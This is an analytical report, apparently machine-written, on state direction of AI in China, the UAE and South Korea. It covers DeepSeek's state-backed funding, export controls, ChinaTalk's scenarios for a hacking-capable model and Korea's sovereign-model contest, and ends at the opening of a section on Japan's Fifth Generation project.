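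### AI 2027's forecast for 2026

In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits the state to the race in mid-2026, and the leading companies then begin to merge their research.

| Sign | In the scenario by the end of 2026 | In China during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | A collective uses almost half of the country's compute | Shared network, but companies keep their own capacity |
| Merged teams | Companies share research through a growing collective led by DeepCent | Companies release rival models |
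| Secrecy | Research moves towards a closed national site | Export limits under discussion; many weights still public |
| Restricted staff | Top researchers start to merge into one group | Travel controls at several private companies |

The scenario's central prediction, the merger, had not visibly come true by late November. ByteDance, with about a fifth of data-centre capacity, comes closest to matching the collective's share of compute, but it is a private company that uses that capacity largely for its own business. The scenario was closer to the truth about the state's growing wish to protect AI secrets, though the controls on staff came without the merger that accompanies them in the scenario.

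Xi's own behaviour was ambiguous. In February, at the technology park outside Beijing, he told entrepreneurs and officials that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. In July, about when China's leader joins the race in *AI 2027*, Xi gave his first keynote speech at the Shanghai conference, which focused mainly on openness and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. A leader secretly preparing a national project could give that speech, but the scenario would not lead a reader to expect it.

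The timelines behind the scenario have since been pushed back, so a Chinese merger in 2027 or later would still fit its general account, but would not make the 2026 forecast correct.

### Rivalry between provinces and companies

Local competition makes AI spread quickly, but it also wastes chips. In recent years, local governments have rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking that the area had enough electricity or customers. Many state companies and agencies also run their own small computing sites instead of using a large cloud provider. These sites all draw on the same scarce supply of chips, and the small ones use them less efficiently.

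The five-year plan is meant to give Beijing more say over where data centres go. Overbuilding was still a concern in November, when an official Communist Party publication warned against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). Central planners must rely on local officials whose careers depend on attracting investment, so a mayor may formally comply while still looking for ways to justify building the next data centre in his city.

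Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to resist state control. Graylin reports that central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies hoping to expand abroad often refuse because foreign customers may distrust a firm with a state shareholder. Chinese developers earn little from text models at home, so they increasingly rely on foreign customers for growth. A national project that closed off their models would cost them this foreign income.

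The five-year plan supports both state control and company autonomy. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that it gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods, partners and spending when they work on state-funded projects. The government wants companies to lead because state laboratories have been poor at turning discoveries into products. Moving researchers from companies into a single state project would make that problem worse.

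### How chip shortages favour central control

When AI chips are scarce, the power to allocate them gives officials influence over research, even if the state owns none of the companies involved. Suppose SMIC can make 100,000 AI chips in a year and Chinese companies want 300,000. ByteDance might buy most of them if they went to the highest bidders, but officials dividing them up could favour a weapons laboratory, a state telephone company or the developer with the most promising research.

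Huawei's latest system could strengthen that influence. It fills 160 cabinets and connects up to 8,192 Huawei chips so that they work almost like one computer, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects its first users to be Huawei itself and state-backed organisations. He thinks an independent developer such as Moonshot will keep training its main models on Nvidia chips for as long as it can get them abroad.

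In November the US government extended its chip controls to some overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If the new controls work, more developers will have to depend on chips made in China, and therefore on the officials who help to allocate them.

Chinese AI companies that cannot raise enough money privately may have to accept state funding and the conditions attached to it. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder has said his company cannot afford to train the largest models. Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 per cent of the companies' expected capital spending for 2026. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's study, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run.

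Officials could still spread scarce chips and money among several developers to keep them competing, so a single project is not inevitable. They have some reason to do this, since competition produced DeepSeek and the other companies that brought China close to the frontier. A clearer sign of a change in policy would be a decision to send most of SMIC's AI chips to one developer, leaving its rivals without enough.

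## DeepSeek and the Chinese state

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 without state money, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran, paid for its research. By late 2026 a national investment fund and several state-owned companies had bought into DeepSeek. Some of its staff reportedly needed official permission to go abroad by then, and the company had to register with the government before licensing its models overseas. The evidence for these changes ranges from company registry filings to remarks by unnamed people.

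### From hedge fund to national asset

According to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only source of funds until June 2026. The newsletter also mentions a "five-year policy" of refusing outside money, but DeepSeek was then only about three years old, so the newsletter's details need checking against other reports.

Senior officials noticed DeepSeek shortly before foreign investors did. On 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang heard comments on a draft government report. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply as investors reacted to how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built its models. On 17 February, Liang was among the heads of many private companies who met Xi Jinping. Chinese state media covered both meetings, so it is well established that senior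 officials were paying attention to DeepSeek, but the invitations do not show that they were telling it what to build.

The best evidence of state direction concerns chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. It missed its planned May launch.

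Later reports fit this account. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, describes DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026 as using Chinese chips for inference (running a model after training). Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that DeepSeek had helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies improve how their products run powerful models. If the Financial Times was right, official encouragement delayed DeepSeek by several months, but the company could give up the attempt when it failed, whereas a laboratory under direct state command might have had to keep trying.

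Staff have less choice about the travel limits. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes how these grew. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some engineers already had to report their foreign trips. Some people now need approval to travel, and officials choose them by how important they seem to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry replied to its questions. The limits are probably real, but it is unclear how many DeepSeek employees they cover.

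The state may also be investigating the company. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, cites a September 2026 Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was looking into DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot. The regulator reportedly suspected them of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. This account is third-hand, and the evidence is much weaker than for the travel limits.

### What the state's money buys

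In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. ETO summarises a Chinese report that the company raised 50 billion yuan, including 30 billion from institutions such as the Chinese government, while Liang kept full voting control. The Wall Street Journal's sources support most of this, putting the total at more than $7.4 billion (about 50 billion yuan) and Liang's own contribution at around $3 billion. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters reported similar terms but could not verify them.

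Liang kept control of DeepSeek through a limited partnership. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, reportedly put 10 billion yuan into the partnership, which Liang manages and which took a stake in DeepSeek. Tencent shares in any gains, but Liang decides how the partnership votes. Tencent cannot sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, got better terms. It invested in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no five-year wait. But it paid only about $150 million, which buys roughly 0.3 per cent of a company worth over $50 billion. The newsletter's headline about "the only outside vote" is accurate but a little misleading, since a stake that small carries very little voting power. The terms that Reuters reported do not include a veto. According to Mint, the fund had at one stage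 planned to lead the round, so either Liang or the fund must have changed course.

Registry filings are firmer evidence of Liang's control than anonymous sources. ciw.news cites an April 2026 filing that shows he put new capital into the company and raised his direct stake from 1 to 34 per cent. A partnership he controls held the other 66 per cent.

A second round followed in October. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, reports that this round brought in far more state money.

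| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | Over $50 billion | About $92 billion |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Votes for state investors | National AI fund only, on about 0.3% of the company | None reported |

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised in October, but the reported sum of 105.5 billion yuan is probably about right, based on a rough check against the registry. At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that sum would give the investors 17.1 per cent of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) finds that the second-round investors' partnership holds 17.3 per cent.

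On these numbers, state investors have an interest of about 5 per cent in DeepSeek, made up of 27 per cent of the second-round stake and the small holding from June. The figure may be higher, because the summary lists the chipmakers SMIC and ChangXin Memory as industrial investors, although both have state shareholders. Sam Altman proposed a public stake of about 5 per cent in American AI companies.

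The additional state money brought no additional votes. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that second-round investors also put their money into a partnership and have no say in DeepSeek's decisions. A firm that Liang controls cut its share of that partnership from 83 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. Liang could therefore give up nearly all of the partnership's gains without giving the investors its votes.

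In return for its money, the state gets a share of future profits, very limited voting rights and closer business ties. China Mobile and China Telecom, two state telecoms companies that invested, run data centres, and SMIC makes scarce AI chips, so DeepSeek has good reason to keep them happy. DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai, which requires official approval. Citic Securities, another state-backed investor, is reportedly helping with the listing.

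The shares do not let the state choose DeepSeek's next model or replace its research leaders. Officials would more likely use export rules to hold back a release. Those rules, like the travel limits, apply regardless of who owns the company.

Reports give different reasons why Liang took outside money, but they may both be right because they concern different rounds. According to ciw.news, he raised the first round because competitors were poaching his researchers and DeepSeek needed an agreed valuation before it could price share options for its staff. The Information's sources say he doubled the target for the second round because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and he feared an AI bubble. The second explanation is more worrying for DeepSeek's independence, because the company will keep needing chips, and state investors supplied much more of the money once it needed a larger sum.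 So far, however, Liang has been able to take their money on his own terms.

### Manus and foreign buyers

Beijing was much more forceful with Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Manus began in China and later moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy it for about $2 billion. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the sale, the state planning agency led a security review, and on 27 April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the deal. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg.

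By July officials were considering broader rules. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that Beijing was consulting companies about how to stop the West acquiring its advanced technology and "star start-ups", according to a Hoover Institution press list. Reuters relied on three unnamed people for its report of separate talks about foreign access to China's best models, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). Neither report shows that officials had chosen a policy.

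In October the Ministry of Commerce turned part of this into law. Companies must now register before control of certain Chinese technologies passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that this effectively codifies the Manus case. Under the proposed permanent rules, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company moved to Singapore first. The change hardly affects DeepSeek, which no foreigner could buy without Liang's consent. It matters much more to founders of small start-ups who hope to sell to an American company.

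### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

Rules on foreign buyers leave open what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built a dangerous model. American models such as Mythos, Anthropic's system with strong hacking skills, had already made officials keener to protect China's own models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had built a model, GLM 6, that was as good at hacking as Mythos, and described three scenarios for what might follow.

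In the first version, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of the launch, as it did with earlier models. Security experts then discover that GLM 6 can find unknown flaws in software. Nobody can withdraw the published weights, and the Chinese government, which would like foreign companies to depend on Chinese AI, accepts the damage. Later models need a licence that covers hacking ability as well as political content.

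In the second version, Z.ai discovers the danger before the launch and takes the model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Ministries and important state companies, such as the electricity company State Grid, get access first, followed by large technology companies and then the public. ChinaTalk calls this "Glasswing with Chinese Characteristics", after Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of limited access to Mythos. The most believable part is that no bureaucrat wants the blame for a release that goes wrong, so the testing drags on until American models have pulled further ahead.

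In the third scenario, the regulator extends its existing model registry, requiring companies to report every major update and give the government exclusive access for as long as it wants. Ministries and the armed forces keep the full GLM 6, while the public gets a weakened version. Z.ai receives a lucrative contract, and officials pressure other developers to hand over their compute. China then uses the model to hack poorly defended foreign governments.

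This last version has the four parts of a testable scenario: a trigger (a dangerous model), a lever (the registry), an institution (a private laboratory working for the security services) and an effect on rivals (cyberattacks). It also needs fewer new arrangements than *AI 2027*, because the state takes over the use of one model without first merging the companies or building a national research site. The transfer of compute is the weakest step, because other developers would be giving up their own businesses and ChinaTalk describes no payment to them.

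ChinaTalk's writers disagree about the odds. Three of them give the secret version only 10 to 20 per cent and put staged release first or joint first, at 45 to 65 per cent. Jordan, one of the three, thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state to produce frontier breakthroughs. Irene Zhang considers the secret version the most likely, at 45 per cent. She points to China's record of secret strategic projects, including its early work on nuclear weapons, and argues that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. But she acknowledges that China has few star researchers and that many of them have lived abroad, so in her scenario the state partly absorbs Z.ai instead of building a laboratory from scratch.

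### What happened after July

The most relevant later event came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model passed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file), or a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures.

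ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have reached about a fifth of the first threshold and that only four recent Chinese models exceed the second. None of those four is DeepSeek's, so the company's current models would come under the rule mainly through the rankings. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

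The draft is fairly lenient towards open release. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. In June, by contrast, the US government restricted foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic had never published.

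A temporary requirement to register exports took effect immediately. On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The account assured companies that they could continue "their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Such an account is good evidence of the message Beijing wants to send, but weaker evidence of how officials will handle a difficult application.

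These events support the first scenario, or at least its ending, in which companies keep publishing weights under a licensing system. They are only a partial test, because none of the registered models is known to match Mythos at hacking. In June a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model that does before the end of the year.

The draft would also give Beijing some of the powers it needs for staged release. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting certain AI technologies that generate malicious code, and a licence requirement for some that find software flaws. Officials could use the licence requirement to withhold a model like GLM 6 from foreign users. But these export rules would not limit who may use a model inside China, which the second and third scenarios both require. There is no public sign of the third scenario,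 although it might be happening without outsiders seeing it.

### Open weights and a secret project

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which is strong evidence that the company is not the centre of a secret national project. A government trying to build a lead over the United States would give part of it away with every release, since OpenAI or the Pentagon can download the model and study it. Liang recently promised investors that he would keep developing open-source technology while pursuing AGI. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the company is now spending more on open-source models for use in China and abroad.

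The funding rounds also suggest that the state is not using DeepSeek to hide its main AGI project. DeepSeek has dozens of investors, and outsiders have put in more than 130 billion yuan. Many of these outside investors are private companies that expect a return. DeepSeek will also have to publicly disclose a good deal about its finances before it lists its shares.

Open weights reveal only part of a company's work. Chinese developers generally keep their training data and code private, so a foreign laboratory cannot simply repeat their work. If DeepSeek also kept a stronger model for the government, it would need enough compute for both, and the cost of chips was one of its reasons for raising more money. Giving the public model extra training in hacking would be much cheaper and much easier to hide than building a separate system a generation ahead.

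Publishing weights is compatible with milder forms of state control. Cheap open models win foreign users for China and take business from American companies, so Beijing has reason to allow them. Partly because the state invested in DeepSeek, Jordan suspects that a national strategy of using cheap AI to undermine American competitors may be emerging, though he does not think China has one yet. Under such a strategy, officials would want DeepSeek to keep publishing its weights, and open release would be a form of state direction.

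Beijing may not have decided how tightly to control open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July speech, which some took as a firm endorsement of open models, also called for security and "controllability". He concludes that the government wants both openness and control but has yet to decide on the balance. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly reads the October proposal as a reminder that Beijing could stop the outflow of models.

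## State-led AI programmes in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and South Korea direct the development of AI more openly than the US government does, though neither is a contender to lead the field. In the UAE, the emirate of Abu Dhabi owns or backs the main developers. South Korea's government leaves the work to private companies and makes them compete for publicly funded computing power. Both countries depend on Nvidia's chips.

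### Abu Dhabi's developers

Abu Dhabi divides its AI work among several bodies. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, built the open-weight Falcon models, including one with 180 billion parameters that it trained in 2023 on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. MBZUAI, a state university for AI, houses the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops the K2 models. G42 is a state-backed technology group whose investors also include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Its subsidiary Core42 runs data centres, and G42 worked with MBZUAI on Jais, an Arabic-English model. MGX, the emirate's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

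Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both G42 and MGX. The government has so much influence over the money, data centres and researchers that it could probably merge them into a single national project fairly easily. It has not done so, and the institute and the university still train separate families of models.

The university's latest release is K2 Horizon, a set of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes the smallest as suitable for watches and the largest as a competitor to the leading open-weight models. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, wanted to show regulators that a model can be both open and competitive, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source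 models with training data, code*. The institute promised to publish the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, but the training data were still missing a day after the launch, as Cornelißen noted in *K2 Horizon* (2026).

The claims about K2 Horizon's performance come from its developer. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reports a record for openness, which is not evidence of a record for capability. South Korea's science ministry gave indirect evidence of the UAE's position in August, when it said that a Korean model with a score of 47 on a widely used index was the best from any country outside the United States and China. Any Emirati model on the index at that time must have scored lower, but K2 Horizon appeared two weeks later.

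### Chips with an expiry date

The UAE secured advanced US AI chips more through diplomacy than through skill at building models. The US government used to block large exports of these chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China. In 2025 it let the UAE buy up to 35,000, according to Wilkins in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*. A Commerce Department rule of July 2026 went much further and let G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the department justified this partly by the UAE's help in the war against Iran.

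The permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 become US companies or obtain new approval. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen anything like the 17-word clause that sets this condition. It is unclear whether registering in an American state would be enough or G42 would have to sell most of its shares to an American owner, which it has reportedly discussed. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the permission without restructuring.

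If Washington insists, Abu Dhabi will have to choose between its chips and its ownership of G42. Changing suppliers would not help, because chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval and do not yet match Nvidia's best for training. The UAE has some leverage because it has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and American forces use bases on its territory.

Chips in the UAE are not necessarily under its control either. The July rule also covers eight American companies building there, and OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others are helping to build Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project. Abu Dhabi supplies the land and energy and can presumably charge for them, but it cannot order OpenAI to train an Emirati model. Abu Dhabi also bears the risks of operating in a war zone. Strikes in March hit two of Amazon's facilities, and in September the company said it could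 not restore access to data held only in one of its UAE zones.

Known Emirati spending is mostly on infrastructure and shares. Core42 raised $550 million from HSBC in June and is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February, but no Gulf investor owns as much as 5 per cent of the company. These sums show that Abu Dhabi has plenty of money for AI, but not how much it spends on its own models, including K2 Horizon.

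### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the project aimed to produce a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The government chose five teams: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and the AI subsidiary of the games company NC. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, did not make the shortlist. The state would provide computing power and data, then eliminate the weaker teams in stages.

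The first round of eliminations was in January 2026. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that LG led in all three categories. Teams also had to train their models from scratch, and the ministry eliminated Naver, an early favourite, because it had adapted existing foreign models. The ministry also eliminated NC AI.

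The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it opened a second round of applications for the empty place. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined to apply. An employee of a start-up complained that organising a large consortium was a heavy burden for a small company. Motif Technologies, another start-up, eventually took the place.

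In August the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI ability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said Motif's model was technically outstanding but less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, but in November the ministry still listed only the other three teams as contestants.

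The scoring system explains how this could happen. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), a Korean account of the ministry's briefing. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points in the contest. The best and worst teams were five points apart in the user evaluation, so a team could lose that entire lead there.

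The project's stated target was near-frontier performance, but it eliminated the team that was closest on the index the ministry itself used. Rewarding usability is reasonable if the government wants Korean factories and offices to use the models, but that is a different goal from the one it had announced.

### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

Each surviving team received about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. The ministry valued this at roughly 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (about $90 million) for all three. A B200 does at most about two and a half times as much work as an H100, so each team had the equivalent of perhaps 2,500 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's average number of H100 equivalents in 2025 is nearly 700 times as high. The companies may also have used their own chips, but the state's contribution alone is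 unlikely to produce a frontier model.

The government came to the same conclusion. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in October that supporting teams with 1,000 chips each was not enough to keep up with the frontier, and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources. In the same interview, he called parity with the richest American companies unrealistic but thought a model close to China's best was achievable (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

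The South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a separate "frontier AI" project due to start in March 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Companies must provide matching funds. The government would take equity, possibly in a company created for the purpose, so that the public could share in any returns.

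The concentration Ryu argues for accounts for only part of the increase in computing power. Pooling the three teams' chips would have given one developer 3,000. The frontier project would have 10,000, each of them more powerful, so most of the increase would come from higher spending.

The project is still small compared with its Chinese rivals. An opposition lawmaker estimated that public and private investment could create a company with 16 trillion won (about $12 billion) in capital. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than that in October 2026.

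The lawmaker's main complaint was about favouritism. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that officials had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자* (이, 2026) reports that they switched to an open call and public investment because the increase from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 might look like a gift to chosen companies. The ministry has not decided the legal form or the size of the public stake. The original contest continues, and *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports doubts about how the two programmes will divide the work. The two finalists are due to be chosen in February 2027, and the ministry plans to offer them places in the frontier project first.

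Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry will get 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and training people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation* (2026). The 4.6 trillion is close to the 4.7 trillion planned for the frontier project, but the two figures may not cover the same items. A separate public-private growth fund had already provided AI companies with more than 8 trillion won in investment and other support by November, according to UA.News' *South Korean fund to invest $7.55 billion in AI sectors*. The widely reported contest accounts for a small part of state spending on AI.

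### How far behind the Korean models are

On 2 December the best Korean model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 14, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. These figures come from IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, a Chinese report based on the Korean outlet The Elec.

| Developer | Index score, August 2026 | Index score, 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 (Motif 3) | Not listed |
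| Upstage | 37 (Solar Open2) | 14 (Solar Pro 4) |
| SK Telecom | 35 (A.X K2) | 9 (A.X K2) |
| LG AI Research | 31 (K-EXAONE 2.0) | 8 (K-EXAONE, version not given) |

The two columns use different versions of the index. SK Telecom's A.X K2 fell from 35 to 9 because the tests changed, so the drop does not show a decline in Korean AI. The gap with the leading model is still very large on the newer index, where 95 per cent of the leader's score would be about 63. Upstage's model also averaged 50 minutes per task, compared with 6.8 minutes for similar models.

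LG's own figures are much more favourable. In November it reported that K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of its contest model, was roughly level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 on tasks that require an AI to use tools (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026). On one test of office automation, its score rose from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks. However, LG ran the tests itself and compared its model with DeepSeek's light version rather than its best (이, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, 2026). GLM was still about five points ahead on a software test.

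LG had received the lowest benchmark score in the August round, so it had good reason to concentrate on benchmarks. Its improvement may be real but narrower than it looks. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, warned that if the contest gives a global index too much weight, the national budget will be "optimised" for a foreign leaderboard. A contest that gives such an index little weight has the opposite problem, as Motif's elimination showed. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tailored its model to the tests, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

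### Direction, money and imported chips

South Korean state direction had its clearest effect through the rule that models be trained from scratch. Naver's entry suggests that at least one large company would otherwise have saved money by building on foreign work. The rule gave the country several teams with experience training models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which would be useful if foreign suppliers cut off access. It also eliminated one of the strongest companies from the contest, and it did not bring Korean models close to the frontier.

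The state is also creating demand for Korean models. At least half of the usage of "AI for Everyone", a free public service due on 15 December, must go to the operators' own Korean models, and at least 30 per cent to those of other Korean companies. Foreign models can handle at most a fifth, and that share gets no public funding. These quotas ensure that people will use Korean models, whatever their quality. The government had claimed that the service matched 90 per cent of the performance of foreign paid services, but the index scores make that hard to believe without knowing which models and tests it used.

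The effect of the subsidised chips is harder to judge. LG and SK Telecom were developing AI before the contest and might have trained large models anyway. Motif joined months after the others and still had the best index score in August, which suggests that skill mattered more than the length of state support. No comparable group of Korean companies received the money without the rules, so the effects of the money and the rules cannot be properly separated.

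The decision to publish nearly everything about K2 Horizon is the most plausible effect of state direction in Abu Dhabi. A company that depended on selling access would have less reason to give away its data and methods. The link is still uncertain, because universities often publish their work and the institute's researchers may have wanted to do so anyway. Money helped the institute set up laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, and American permission made the most advanced chips available. These advantages did not require the state to own the developer, since a rich government could have funded a private one.

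### Ownership or competition

Because Abu Dhabi owns its developers, it can direct them without holding a contest, facing appeals from losing companies or persuading a private board. Ownership is less useful for finding out which team is best. South Korea's contest brought in a little-known start-up that publicly beat two of the country's largest companies on the index. Ryu admitted that the contest also stigmatised the losers. Naver and Kakao did not return when the government invited them, so repeated elimination can reduce the number of competitors.

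European politicians have begun to propose state-run AI too, as Italy's Five Star Movement did in September 2026, according to Il Foglio.

A state has to obtain chips whether it owns its AI developers or subsidises private ones. South Korea is in a safer position because it is a close American ally and its companies make much of the world's advanced memory, which is one reason Belfield wanted it in his allied partnership. The UAE owns more of its AI industry but has less control over its supplies, and Washington could make access to chips conditional on a change in that ownership.

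South Korea is moving partway towards the Emirati arrangement. Public shareholding and a concentrated supply of chips would give the government a larger role than it had when it organised a contest, and a new jointly owned company could become something close to a single national project. According to 김 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모와 프론티어 AI, 별개 사업 아냐"*, Bae has described both Korean programmes as essentially ways of supporting companies with chips. If the final terms give the state no say over research or release, the frontier project will simply be a much larger subsidy.

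## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the foreign programmes that followed

The South Korean and Emirati programmes are still running, so it is too early to judge their results. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, is a completed case of state-directed AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted computers that could reason. The project built working machines, but industry hardly used them. The United States and Britain started their own programmes, which together cost more than Japan's.

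### What the ministry set out to build

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes the project's goal as computers that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and communicate in ordinary human language. Engineers distinguished the first four generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips with thousands of transistors. The fifth generation would be defined by its ability to process knowledge as well as data.

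Foreigners disagreed about Japan's motives. John McCarthy, an American founder of AI, wrote in a 1983 draft, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, that many people, including many Japanese, thought the country relied too much on imported science. He described the project as one attempt to stop copying. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation. Both motives are milder than the one many American experts feared, a bid to dominate computing. MITI also invited foreign research institutes to take part and presented interim results at international conferences.

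MITI set up a central institute in Tokyo, known as ICOT, to run the project. Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent it young researchers, who worked together for a few years and then returned to their employers. The companies also built the hardware. The state directed the project and the research team was partly merged, but the government did not own the companies, and they kept competing to sell their ordinary computers.

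### The bet on logic

ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of a list of steps, as the basis for both its software and its machines. For example, a program might contain the facts that Hanako is Taro's mother and Taro is Jiro's father, and a rule that a grandmother is a parent's mother. When asked for Jiro's grandmother, the computer works out that she is Hanako, and each such step of reasoning is called an inference.

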